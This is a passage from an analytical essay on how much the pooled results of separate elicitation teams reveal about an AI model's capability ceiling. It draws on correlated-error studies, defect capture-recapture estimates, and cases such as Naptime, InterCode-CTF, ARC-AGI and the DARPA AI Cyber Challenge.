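In data from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 completed 39 of 58 chains of coding requests with mini-swe-agent and 31 with OpenAI's Codex. The outcome was the same on 44 chains (76 percent). Chance agreement is 51 percent, so error consistency is 0.51. Across all the models and scaffolds tested, there were 264 cases in which the same model failed a chain with both mini-swe-agent and another scaffold. In 139 of them, the first failure was at the same request.

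This overlap doesn't by itself prove that the setups share a weakness, because some requests are harder than others. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, the two independent teams would agree on 82 percent of the tasks and have an error consistency of 0.64.

One way to allow for difficulty is to shuffle the results. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did this with nine language models from seven families. The models classified how one sentence relates to another, and their answers were scored against the majority opinion of 100 people. Kohli sorted 1,000 items into three groups by how much the people had disagreed, then shuffled each model's errors within each group. This preserves the models' error rates and the rough difficulty of the items but breaks any other link between the models' errors. The average correlation between errors was 0.06 in the shuffled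 data and 0.39 in the real data. Items within a group still vary in difficulty, so this method can't remove the whole effect of difficulty.

For elicitation teams, the measure of difficulty should likewise come from a source other than their results, such as the time people need for each task. If an analyst estimates difficulty from the teams' results, tasks that need a browser the teams lack will look hard, and adjusting for difficulty will then remove the overlap the analyst is looking for.

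How the teams failed also matters. Error consistency counts two failures as agreement even if they have nothing in common. For multiple-choice tests, Goel's team developed a version called CAPA that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. For agents, someone has to compare the logs. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that researchers sorted 56 failures on CORE-Bench, another agent benchmark, by cause. They found that similar scores can hide very different failures, even for the same model in different scaffolds.

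An overlap in errors across tasks indicates how well one team's result on a task predicts another's. It differs from the ρ in the table, which concerns total scores, and it gives no information about tasks that every team failed.

The other source of evidence is a record of who reused what. For each team, the record would list the scaffold and the code it came from, the prompts, tools, budget and access, and which other teams' results the team had seen. Such a record can explain overlap and reveal limits that all the teams shared, but it can miss connections that the teams don't know about or don't disclose. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that two models, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

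### Programs written independently

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Software engineers have proposed making critical systems safer by having several people each write a version of the same program and using the output that most versions agree on. How well this works depends on whether the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program for a simplified missile-defense problem without consulting the others. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and checked the results against those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

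Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give wrong results at limited precision. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do at 180 degrees. In a preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both universities, so a record of contact between the students would not have predicted them.

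Knight and Leveson's calculation assumed that each program was equally likely to fail on every test, so difficult inputs could explain some of the excess. In elicitation, all the teams may fail a task because it is beyond the model's ability or because they share a misconception, and only in the second case do their scores understate what the model can do. The study also covered only one problem, and its programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines.

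One of their possible explanations is that testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. Elicitation teams that fix failures on a development set may likewise remove the faults peculiar to their own setup and keep the ones every team has. Their scores would then move closer together while the shared shortfall stayed the same.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work showing that combining several programs can still improve reliability when their failures are related. Similarly, another elicitation team may raise the best score even if it shares many weaknesses with the others.

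### Errors that language models share

Most research on shared errors in AI compares different models. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten possible answers, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. In that dataset, a shared developer and a shared basic architecture each raised agreement by about 7 percentage points.

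Kim's team also found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for developer and architecture. Goel's team found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If the same applies to elicitation teams, the best ones, whose scores matter most for estimating the ceiling, may have the most in common.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two answers is better. Five small open models, each prompted in two styles, gave ten judgments per item. The errors in these judgments had an average correlation of 0.21, so by the formula for the average, the ten were worth 3.5 independent judges. Changing the prompt style did not lower the correlation on the main dataset. Three of the strongest models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but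 their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

Some of the overlap in strong models' errors may come from wrong labels. When a label is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. If 3 percent of the labels were wrong, the errors of three otherwise independent judges, each with a measured accuracy of 92 percent, would still have a correlation of about 0.3. Hossain's team found that changing up to 10 percent of the labels at random barely affected the correlation for small models, but those models made far more errors of their own. Flawed benchmark tasks would likewise make the best elicitation teams look more dependent on one another than they are.

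A panel can have a higher effective number than another and still be less accurate. Adding five weak judges to a panel of six strong ones doubled its effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. The three strongest judges alone had an effective number of 1.4 and reached 93.3 percent. An organizer could similarly raise the effective number of elicitation teams by recruiting weak ones that have little chance of beating the best score.

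Correlations are even higher in forecasting, but they are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), so events that nobody could have predicted increase the correlation. For example, two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads will always have identical errors, even though neither has made a mistake.

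None of these studies measured separate teams eliciting the same model. Because such teams also share the model, their failures may well overlap more than the judges' or forecasters' did.

### Climate models and their common error

Climate scientists face a similar problem when they average the results of many models. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared 24 models with observations from 1979 to 1999. They mapped each model's errors for 35 quantities, such as rainfall and cloud cover, and calculated how strongly the maps resembled each other. One of their two methods gives

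effective number = n² / (sum of all squared correlations)

The sum includes each pair of models twice and each model's correlation of 1 with itself. The result is a third kind of effective number. For eight teams with ρ = 0.5, it is 2.9, compared with 3.9 for the best score and 1.8 for the average, so effective numbers from different formulas are not directly comparable.

After the researchers removed the error pattern that the models had in common, the 24 models had an effective number of 7.5 by this method and about 9 by the other. Nine pairs still had unusually similar errors, and according to records, such pairs came from the same research center or shared code. When the researchers left the common error in, the effective number fell to between three and four.

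Climate scientists can measure the common error because they have observations of the real climate, but elicitation teams have no observed ceiling to compare their scores with. An analyst can therefore measure how far each team's score is from the average, but not how far the average is from the ceiling.

### Physical constants

Measurements in physics show that a whole field can agree on a wrong value. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, describe an error in Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the electron's charge. The value turned out 15 years later to be wrong by 0.6 percent, three times his stated standard error, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Anyone who repeated his experiment with the same viscosity would have reproduced the error.

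In 1986, Henrion and Fischhoff checked how often physicists' errors exceeded their stated uncertainty. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7 percent missed by more than their 98 percent intervals allowed, when only 2 percent should have. In seven other sets of measurements, the share ranged from 7 to 57 percent. The physicists' error estimates allowed too little for mistakes they didn't know about, and a margin based on the spread between elicitation teams has the same weakness.

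Scientists may also influence one another. According to *Escape from Zanzibar*, measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometers per second below today's. Some historians and physicists call this a bandwagon effect, a tendency for experiments from the same period to agree. Elicitation teams could converge in the same way if they look hard for faults when they score below a published result but stop once they match it.

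The clearest warning comes from measurements of a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter. The six made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but more accurate measurements since then have consistently differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Henrion and Fischhoff report that nothing known about the experimental procedures explains the difference.

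## When outside researchers beat the developer's reported score

More accurate measurements eventually exposed the error in the early asymmetry experiments. AI models sometimes get a similar check, when one group publishes a score and another later gets a higher one from the same model on the same tasks. The higher score is still only a lower bound on the ceiling, so apart from luck,

shortfall of the first score ≥ later score − first score

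A higher score from a later team shows that the first team under-elicited the model only if both teams used the same model and tasks, and the later team stayed within the budget and access that define the ceiling. Many striking comparisons don't meet these conditions. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the ARC puzzles, rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. The two winners were different systems, so the rise is not evidence that anyone under-elicited the first one.

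The first score also often comes from someone other than the model's developer. Meta published the first CyberSecEval 2 scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC contests, tests companies' models. In one case below, OpenAI beat an outside tester's score for its own model.

### What Naptime changed

In Meta's test on CyberSecEval 2, the model received a whole C++ program and could reply only with a single string meant to exploit the flaw. It couldn't write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research group Project Zero, gave the model a code browser, Python, a debugger and up to 16 steps per try. They had been developing this scaffold, Naptime, since mid-2023.

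In the headline results, scores rose from 5 to 100 percent on buffer overflows and from 24 to 76 percent on advanced memory corruption, a test in which the model has to crash a program. Both higher scores allow several tries. Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's prompt with the same numbers of tries, so readers can separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of retrying. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's average scores, which include partial credit.

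| Test and setup | 1 try | 10 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, Meta's prompt | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Memory corruption, Naptime | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, the scaffold clearly raised the score. Naptime allows up to 16 steps per try, a bigger budget than one short answer, but Meta's prompt scored only 0.20 even with 20 answers.

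The second headline is much less well supported. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper, and neither of the two models that Glazunov and Brand retested from that paper had scored 0.24. They also added a tool that detects memory errors more reliably, which by itself doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.32. They found, too, that many of the generated programs crashed on almost any unexpected character, which was an unintended easy solution. The memory corruption rows in the table include the detection tool and exclude the easy crash. With 20 tries each, the scaffold added 23 points, less than half of the 52 in the headline.

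Other models gained very different amounts. On buffer overflows with 20 tries, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 0.02 to 0.99, while GPT-3.5 Turbo rose only from 0.19 to 0.21. Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of ability before it can chain so many tools together. But their own prompt was part of the problem because, like Meta's, it never mentioned that the program had a vulnerability to exploit. Adding one sentence that said so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Glazunov and Brand had shown that others under-elicited models, but their own first result for Flash was also at least 46 points too low.

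### Five weeks on InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 hacking exercises at high-school level. Petrov and Volkov cite it as a second example of under-elicitation, saying that GPT-4o's reported success rate was up to 40 percent and that Palisade reached 92 percent in five weeks. The 40 percent was actually GPT-4's score in the original test, not GPT-4o's, according to *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), which describes Palisade's work.

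The case still holds after the correction, because Turtayev's team also ran the original agent design with GPT-4o. They left out 15 tasks, most of which needed websites that no longer existed. Of the remaining 85, the original agent solved 26 with one try per task and 43 with ten. Their improved agent, using only GPT-4o, solved 79 with five tries. It solved 36 more tasks with half as many tries, so the gain over the old agent is at least 42 percentage points.

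Each of those tries could include up to 30 actions, compared with 10 for the old agent, which raised the limit per task from 100 actions to 150. The extra length seems to have mattered little. A version with five tries of 10 actions still solved 77 tasks, while the best version, in which OpenAI's o1-preview did the planning, solved 81.

The changes were ordinary. The old agent received only its last five actions and the first 500 characters of each result. The new one received its whole history, had the usual hacking tools installed, and used an output format that kept its commands valid. It also wrote a thought before each action, which the team considered its most important improvement. When the team removed one component at a time from the best version, dropping the output format caused the largest loss, 8 tasks. A first team that got most of this right could still have lost several points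 to each remaining mistake.

Contamination might explain some of the score. The researchers told the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven of these took it only one or two turns, so those tasks may have been easy. Remembered flags would inflate the scores in both the old and new scaffolds, so memory doesn't explain the gain well unless the new setup gave the model more chances to recall them.

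### When the budget is most of the method

GPT-4o scored about 5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC puzzles, when testers asked it directly for the answer. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt instead had it write 2,048 programs for each puzzle, and ARC Prize credits him with a score of 43 percent. Each puzzle's examples serve as a check on the programs, since a program that gets them wrong can't be following the right rule.

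He describes the method in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. The 50 percent in the title is for the public puzzles, with about 8,000 programs per puzzle, so it isn't directly comparable to the 5 and 43. Besides sampling many programs, he used prompts with worked examples of careful step-by-step reasoning and had the model revise some of its programs after seeing their output. Greenblatt says that such additions improved the result substantially over sampling alone.

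Whether the 38-point gain shows a shortfall depends on how the ceiling is defined. The 5 percent score may have been close to the ceiling for a budget of one direct answer, but it was far below the ceiling for a budget of thousands of programs.

### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. A score of 100 percent means finishing every level with no more actions than a human baseline. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished, and 13.3 percent on 25 public ones.

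OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) appeared about three weeks later. OpenAI's staff had read the logs and found that ARC Prize's scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material, the score on the public games rose to 38.3 percent with a sixth of the output tokens, so a larger token budget can't explain the gain.

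The Decoder quotes ARC Prize's reply that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. That is a sensible policy for ranking models, since a ranking doesn't require knowing each model's maximum performance. But it is a mistake to treat the resulting score as that maximum.

Outside researchers also far exceeded OpenAI's own score. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a scaffold called Schema that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games, 57 points above OpenAI's score. This is the clearest case here of outsiders beating a developer.

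Some of those points may come from luck and extra effort. When a game scored below 80, the team ran it again at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. The games are also public, so anyone can adapt a scaffold to them. The 99 percent in the title doesn't count as beating the developer's reported score, because it combines runs of two Claude models.

Claude Opus 5 seems to have had a similar shortfall. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives it 30.16 percent, measured only at the second-highest effort setting because time was short. NVIDIA then reported 100 percent with its agent system AVO, and Strands Agents reported 99.95 percent with an open-source scaffold. These scores may not come from the same tasks, because ARC Prize's leaderboard uses the semi-private games and outside teams usually test on the public ones, which are easier. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 5.5 points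 higher on the public games, and the gains here are about 70 points.

### A retrospective test of the formulas

For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize ran both kinds of setup itself on the semi-private games. Its standard scaffold lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the provider adapter, preserves hidden reasoning and summarizes long histories, much as OpenAI had done in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score for every level of reasoning effort:

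| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Suppose an analyst had seen only the six standard scores and treated them as six teams. The top two are 3.4 points apart, and adding that gap to the best score, 62.7, gives an estimate of 66.1. With a tail exponent of 1, the 80 percent upper limit is 62.7 + 4 × 3.4 = 76.3. The adapter scored 99.9, well above that limit. Its run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best standard run. The 95 percent limit would have been 127, which is above the adapter's score but too high to be useful.

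Six settings of one scaffold aren't independent teams, and a limit of 76.3 might be accurate for further runs with the same scaffold. But if the ceiling permits the adapter, all six runs fell at least 37 points short, and the formula did not detect this. As in the five-team example, the top scores and the full range suggest different conclusions. The three best standard scores lie within 8 points of each other, while the full range is 45 points. The range was the better guide here, but with the eight older methods for gpt-5-mini, neither the range nor the top gap indicated the new method's gain.

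Extrapolating from repeated tries would also have failed on CyberSecEval 2. In the reruns, the only successes Meta's prompt produced on buffer overflows were partial solutions worth half credit, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off around 0.50 regardless of the number of retries. With a debugger, GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00.

### Lower scores from outsiders

Outside teams also get lower scores than the ones already published. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath. The released model solved about 10 percent when Epoch AI tested it the next April. OpenAI had used a prerelease version with more computing power, and the two tests covered different sets of problems. Because of these three differences, the gap between the scores can't show how well either team elicited the model's capability.

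Outside teams that beat reported scores also had smaller setbacks. When Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's buffer overflow test with one try, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 instead of the published 0.05. On the repaired memory corruption tasks, Naptime lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score with one try from 0.27 to 0.22, although it raised the score with 20 tries from 0.32 to 0.58. On InterCode-CTF, Turtayev and colleagues tried a more elaborate method in which the agent explored five possible actions at each step and kept the most promising, but it did not beat their simpler agent.

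A lower score doesn't invalidate a higher one, but the reason for the gap is worth finding out, since the higher-scoring team may have had a bigger budget, a lucky run or leaked answers.

### Which retests become known

A researcher who raises a famous score from 5 to 100 percent can publish the result, but one who gains a single point after five weeks usually can't and may never mention the attempt. Petrov and Volkov say that later teams sometimes find more "just by luck", and those are the teams that publish.

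The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Let r be how many times more likely a retest is to be published if it finds a large gain. Then

odds of a large gain among published retests = r × odds among all retests

Suppose 20 of 100 retests find a large gain. If all 20 are published along with 8 of the other 80, retests with a large gain are 10 times as likely to be published (r is 10), and 71 percent of the published retests show a large gain. If instead nine out of ten published retests show a large gain, the true rate among all retests is 47 percent when r is 10 and 8 percent when r is 100. Nobody knows r for AI elicitation, so the published cases prove that large shortfalls happen but not how often.

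Researchers also choose which scores to retest, and they tend to choose suspicious ones. OpenAI investigated ARC-AGI-3 because it was puzzled that a model that had beaten Pokémon FireRed scored 7.8 percent on puzzle games. Glazunov and Brand picked a benchmark whose method didn't match how, in their experience, security researchers work. Both suspicions were right. The same effort spent on scores that looked normal would probably have found less, so these gains are a poor guide to how much retesting would raise a randomly chosen benchmark score.

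A fair base rate would require choosing the models and benchmarks before any retest began, ideally at random from all published results. For each one, a new team would get the original tasks, the same model version and a stated budget, and would rerun the old setup alongside its own, as Glazunov and Brand did. The teams would report every result, including failures to improve on the original score. The study would need a fairly large number of retests even if none found a large gain. If 30 independent retests found no gain above 10 points, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate of such gains would still be about 9.5 percent, because 0.905^30 is about 0.05. This bound would apply only to how often a retest finds a large gain. The share of scores with a large shortfall could be higher, because the new teams might miss the same things as the old ones.

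### Whether the gains have shrunk

Developers now put much more work into scaffolds and publish advice on how to run their models, so later outside teams might improve less on the developers' scores. The next table lists cases where the developer and an outside team tested the same model on the same tasks, using scores with equal numbers of tries where they exist.

| Model and test | First score | Later score | What changed | Time and budget |
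|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow | 12% | 100% | Tools and room to reason | 10 tries each, longer tries; in development about a year |
| GPT-4 Turbo, memory corruption | 32% | 55% | The same scaffold | 20 tries each, longer tries |
| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | 51% | 93% | Full history, tools, written thoughts | 5 tries instead of 10, longer tries; five weeks |
| GPT-4o, ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | 43% | Program search | 2,048 programs per puzzle |
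| GPT-5.6 Sol, public ARC-AGI-3 | 13% | 38% | Two memory settings | A sixth of the output tokens; three weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public ARC-AGI-3 | 13% | 95% | Schema | Second run for low-scoring games |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 63% | 99.9% | Provider adapter | $18,817 instead of $26,098 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 70% | 100% | Provider adapter | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon, ARC-AGI-3 | 50% | 97.5% | Provider adapter | – |

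The last two rows are from Faisal. The largest gain in 2026 was 82 points, nearly as large as the 88-point gain in 2024. But all the recent rows come from one benchmark, whose standard scaffold is deliberately minimal. Recent differences are often smaller where the first team had already made a serious attempt. The differences METR found between scaffolds in February were not significant, and on SWE-bench Verified the newer Gemini 3 Pro gained much less from a fuller scaffold than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

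Comparing gains across models also requires care because a gain can't exceed the distance between the standard score and 100 percent. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the adapter's benefit fell from 37 points to 30, but only because the standard score rose while the adapted score was already at the maximum. Harder games might have shown a growing benefit. Weak models can also have small gains, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with Naptime, so the benefit of a better scaffold may first rise with ability and then disappear as standard scores approach the maximum.

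Public tables that mix setups also make the trend hard to follow. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 percent and GPT-6 at 99.95 percent on ARC-AGI-3 without naming the scaffold. The first score comes from the standard scaffold and the second from the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scores 62.7 percent in the standard setup. By that measure, 55 points of the increase came from the newer model and the other 37 from letting it keep its reasoning. ARC Prize now says it will report both setups with labels, which would let readers separate the two effects for each new model.

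## Tests in which the true ceiling was known

ARC Prize's switch to the provider adapter raised the lower bound on GPT-6 Astra's ceiling but did not establish the ceiling itself. Measuring an estimate's error requires knowing the true value beforehand. Researchers have arranged this by planting known defects in documents and software, and by training models to hide a known ability.

The known number means slightly different things in these tests. If a document has 29 known defects, 29 is the maximum score, like 100 percent on a benchmark, but a given group of readers may be unable to find them all. A model trained to hide an ability comes closer to having a known ceiling, because its makers have seen the same model perform at the higher level.

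### Inspectors and known defects

Software companies often have several people separately read a document and list its defects. The review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the use of overlap estimates in such inspections to 1992. Each inspector corresponds to an elicitation team and each defect to a solvable task.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared these estimates with known totals. It used data from two experiments in which NASA professionals read software requirements. The eight documents (four, each in two versions) had 15 to 29 known defects each, and six to eight people read each one. For each document, the researchers formed every possible group of two or more inspectors and estimated the total number of defects from the overlap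 in what each group's members found.

Most estimates were too low. The table gives the median error for small groups.

| Assumption behind the estimate | 2 inspectors | 3 inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| All defects equally easy, all inspectors equally good | −36% | −28% |
| Inspectors differ in skill | −45% | −34% |
| Defects differ in difficulty (jackknife) | −52% | −28% |

With two inspectors, the second row is essentially the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, which missed almost half the defects. It also produced no value for 27 of the 139 pairs, presumably because those inspectors found no defect in common and the formula would have divided by zero. A lack of overlap suggests a large total, so leaving these pairs out lowers the median.

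The jackknife in the last row starts from the number of defects found. In its simplest form, it adds (T − 1)/T times the number that only one of the T inspectors found. With two inspectors, the estimate can therefore never exceed 1.5 times the number found, which is far too low if they missed most of the defects.

With four or more inspectors, the methods that let defects differ in difficulty had median errors of 5 to 16 percent. Briand and colleagues recommend at least four inspectors and the jackknife. Chao's estimate was often closer to the truth, but with four inspectors it was sometimes far too high, in one case about four times the true number. It also fails if no defect was found by exactly two inspectors. With five or more inspectors, extreme overestimates were less likely, and the researchers consider Chao's method useful too.

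For the invented teams A to E, the simplest jackknife gives 67 + 4/5 × 12, or about 77 solvable tasks, compared with 73 from Chao's bound. An error of 5 to 16 percent would be good enough for many purposes, but the NASA inspectors were unusually well suited to the method. They worked separately, didn't specialize in particular kinds of defects, and apparently differed little in skill. Elicitation teams that share a scaffold would solve more of the same tasks, and the estimates from their results would probably be lower.

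In other trials, some estimates were too low and others too high. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute underestimates to assumptions that don't hold in software development. According to Briand and colleagues, inspectors in that trial read a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar errors. When the researchers made one estimate for errors that more than 40 percent of inspectors had found and another for the rest, the total came closer to 38 but was still too low. When they instead separated errors that only one inspector had found from all the others, the total was too high. In a later trial on program code, a standard estimate was consistently too high because the inspectors had already found nearly all the defects.

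### Why a known error doesn't transfer

If an estimate is typically 52 percent too low, multiplying it by about 2.1 would offset the typical error. Briand and colleagues tested this kind of correction by deriving the factor from all the documents but one and applying it to the one left out. For two inspectors, the median error across all documents moved close to zero, but the variance of the jackknife estimates rose 3.7-fold. Multiplying an estimate by k multiplies its variance by k², so the estimates that need the largest correction become the least stable.

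The results for individual documents were worse than the overall median suggested. The corrected estimate was often still much too low when the original had been much too low, and it was too high when the original had been only slightly low. Briand and colleagues concluded that the correction doesn't work for two or three inspectors. So if overlap estimates came to half the number of solvable tasks on one benchmark, an analyst can't simply double the estimate on the next.

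Simple judgment may do about as well as statistical estimates. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, and the median error of their guesses was zero. Individual guesses could still have been far too high or too low, but asking elicitation teams for a similar guess would take almost no effort.

These defects were also fairly natural, since they were mistakes that people had made while writing the documents or had discovered later in development, and the experimenters put them back in. The known totals leave out defects that nobody noticed, so the estimates may have been further below the truth than the table suggests. Walia and Carver (2008) argue in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* that the methods need testing on such natural defects before anyone uses them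 in real projects.

### Seven teams and 63 planted flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, was a much larger test. In its 2025 final, seven teams' automated systems searched real open-source software for security flaws and tried to fix them. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that the systems ran without human help for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organizers had planted 63 flaws, most of them written by hand and modeled on past ones.

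In *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), DARPA reports that at least one system found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86 percent. DARPA first gave the total as 70, which would have made the share 77 percent, and later corrected it to 63, so even a total the organizers had created themselves needed checking. At the semifinal a year earlier, which began with 42 teams, the share found was 37 percent. The tasks were different, but the result shows that having many teams doesn't guarantee a high pooled score.

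The number of submissions and their accuracy imply roughly how many flaws each system found. These counts may include some unplanted flaws.

| Team | Flaws found | Final score | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 392.8 | Unavailable for one project with 7 flaws |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 105.0 | Bug in submitting fixes |
| Theori | 34 | 210.7 | No activity after phase 4 of 7 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 219.4 | No activity after phase 3 of 7 |
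| Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 153.7 | – |
| Shellphish | 28 | 135.9 | Configuration problem |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 9.6 | Crashed |

The final score depended more on fixing flaws than on finding them, so it didn't reflect how well 42-b3yond-6ug had searched. The team found almost as many flaws as the winner but came sixth.

Adding the gap between the top two counts to the highest count gives an estimate of 45, and the 80 percent upper limit for a tail exponent of 1 is 51. Both figures estimate what one similar system could find, so the pooled total of 54 doesn't refute them. But Team Atlanta's system found 43 flaws while missing a project that contained seven. If the system had been able to work on that project and had found more than two of its flaws, it would have beaten the estimate of 45 without any new idea.

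### Overlap estimates against the truth

Suppose every flaw is equally easy to find and the teams are independent. If team i finds nᵢ of N flaws, the expected pooled number is

N × (1 − the product of (1 − nᵢ/N) over all teams)

Setting this equal to 54 and solving for N gives about 54.1, which implies that almost nothing was left to find, although nine planted flaws remained. The estimate depends little on the exact counts. It would still be below 55 if five of the finds by each team except Lacrosse were unplanted flaws. The formula fails because some flaws were hard for all the systems.

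The jackknife allows for this by using the number of flaws that only one team found. With seven teams, its simplest form would give the true total of 63 if 10 or 11 flaws were each found by only one team.

Zhang and colleagues also ran reference tests in the laboratory, which allow more comparisons. They first tried ordinary fuzzing, in which software runs a program on many varied inputs and looks for crashes. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. The competing teams together found 54, including 22 that fuzzing had missed, so the other 32 must be among the 34 that fuzzing found.

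Two agents built on the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were tested on fixing flaws. One was Claude Code, a general coding product, and the other was a simple agent specialized in repairing flaws. Both received an input that triggered the flaw and had three runs. Claude Code fixed 33 flaws and the specialized agent fixed 31. Together they fixed 36 different flaws, so both fixed 28 of the same ones. The competing teams fixed 43, including 16 that neither agent fixed.

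| First search | Second search | Found by both | Lincoln–Petersen estimate | Total that any of them achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding: all teams, 54 | Fuzzing, 34 | 32 | 57 | 56 |
| Fixing: Claude Code, 33 | Specialized agent, 31 | 28 | 37 | 36 |
| Fixing: all teams, 43 | Both Claude agents, 36 | 27 | 57 | 52 |

All three estimates are below 63. The second row most closely resembles elicitation, because two scaffolds ran on the same model. Their overlap implied that only about one more flaw was fixable, yet the competing systems fixed 16 others. That doesn't prove Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have fixed those 16, since the teams could use several models and had bigger budgets. But an analyst with only the two agents' results would have had no evidence that those fixes were possible.

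The third estimate looks much better, partly because breakdowns raised it. The teams failed to fix nine flaws that at least one Claude agent could fix, and Zhang and colleagues think the likely causes were crashes, scheduling and missing reports rather than lack of ability. Fixing those nine as well would have raised the teams' total to 52 and the overlap to 36, lowering the estimate from 57 to 52 (52 × 36 ÷ 36). Random failures reduce overlap, which makes the pool of solvable tasks look larger.

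### What all seven teams missed

The fuzzing test also shows a small shortfall shared by all seven systems. They all used fuzzing but missed the same two flaws, which ordinary fuzzing found in the laboratory. The laboratory test was easier because it ran only on the parts of the software known to contain a flaw, with six hours for each, but it still showed that a method every team had could find those two flaws.

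Many misses came from practical problems rather than the difficulty of the flaws. One project took up about a terabyte once built and could fill a system's disks. Some systems rejected correct findings because they repeated the test only once, while the organizers repeated it 100 times. Others treated five similar flaws in one function as one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied standard techniques could have finished in the top three.

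Neither fuzzing nor any team found the remaining seven. Some required long chains of exact calculation, where language models tend to make mistakes. In one project, several flaws made the program hang in nearly the same way, so software that removes duplicate reports merged them. The easiest one also kept stopping the search before it reached the others. No team had tried to get around this.

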